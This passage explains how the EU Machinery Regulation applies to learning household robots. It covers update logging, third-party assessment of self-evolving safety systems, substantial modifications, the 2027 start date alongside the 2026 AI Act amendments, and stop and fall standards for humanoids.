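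The machine must log interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after the upload. Software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety decisions, which the maker must keep for one year. Both records are only for showing an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the rules. A maker that wants to train on the same data probably needs separate legal grounds, particularly for images from inside a home.

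It must also be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe. Rolling back an update remotely helps meet this requirement, but a robot that has lost its internet connection needs a local way to return to an earlier version or disable a skill.

### When an outside assessor is needed

A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning and performs a safety function. The maker can have the body examine the design, assess the maker's whole quality system or verify each machine. If the learned system is built into a larger machine, only the learned system needs this assessment.

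This requirement may therefore not cover a policy that only pours drinks, but it does cover a learned person detector that signals the action filter to brake, if the detector counts as self-evolving. Whether a component is covered depends on what the maker relies on for safety. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a maker presents the policy's trained refusals as its protection against the robot handing knives to toddlers, the policy itself arguably performs a safety function.

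It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before release counts as self-evolving. As Cristal Standards (2025) notes, the regulation gives no explicit technical definition. The article also warns that the term covers more than many technologists assume.

The narrow reading relies on recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the articles, where the European Union excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment. A frozen network has fixed weights, so its behaviour doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense of the word. On this reading, a robot that receives a newly trained but frozen model every few months might not need third-party assessment either.

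Recital 54 supports the broad reading because it justifies outside assessment by characteristics such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. Recital 55 also supports it, since it describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits a conventional braking program much better than a VLA that learned its movements from examples.

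Although the narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, the broad reading fits the rule's purpose. Fleet learning strengthens the case for the broad reading because the product keeps changing through experience, even if each robot's weights stay fixed between releases. Until an authority or a court decides which reading applies, a maker that uses a learned person detector would be wise to plan for outside assessment.

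The regulation may not cover home robots, because it excludes household appliances intended for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The exclusion doesn't mention robots, so a maker could argue that a table-clearing robot with Wi-Fi is such an appliance. That argument would be weaker for a robot intended for hotels or care homes.

### When an update becomes a substantial modification

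A physical or digital change made after sale is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again.

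If a care home retrains a drinks robot to help residents out of chairs, and the robot needs a wider base to stay upright, the care home legally becomes the manufacturer. A family that makes the same change to its own robot for its own use does not become the manufacturer.

A maker's planned updates fall outside this definition, even when they change the robot's behaviour considerably. The regulation still applies to them, because the original risk assessment must cover foreseeable updates and the hazards of any intended evolution. EU product rules on type examination also generally require the maker to tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity. An update plan should therefore state which behaviours may change, within what limits, and which tests each release must pass, since a statement that the robot will improve over time is too vague to assess.

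### The start date and the 2026 changes

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January, but a correction published on 4 July 2023 moved the date. A Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the 2026 amendments still gives 20 January. Machines put on the market under the old directive before that date may remain on sale.

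The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made those amendments. It keeps the start date but changes how the machinery rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. According to the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, a maker won't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

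The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, all of which affect how a maker handles updates. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A learning robot may therefore fall under the machinery rules for about a year and a half before the new AI requirements apply.

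### Standards for robots that can fall over

If a maker follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, its machine is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This would be particularly useful for humanoids, because parts of the regulation suit machines that stay upright without power. A normal stop must end by cutting power to the motors, which would make many two-legged robots collapse. The regulation permits a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop, and it requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks. It doesn't specify how a robot carrying a hot drink should meet both requirements.

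ISO has been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including legged ones. It was still a working draft in 2025, so a maker should check its current stage before planning around it. Because it covers industrial settings, it doesn't address people at home, such as a toddler behind the robot or a parent asleep on the sofa. A home humanoid would still need to meet ISO 13482, which covers service robots, and undergo its maker's own tests of falling, kneeling and being pushed. The maker should repeat those tests whenever an update changes how the robot walks or what it carries.
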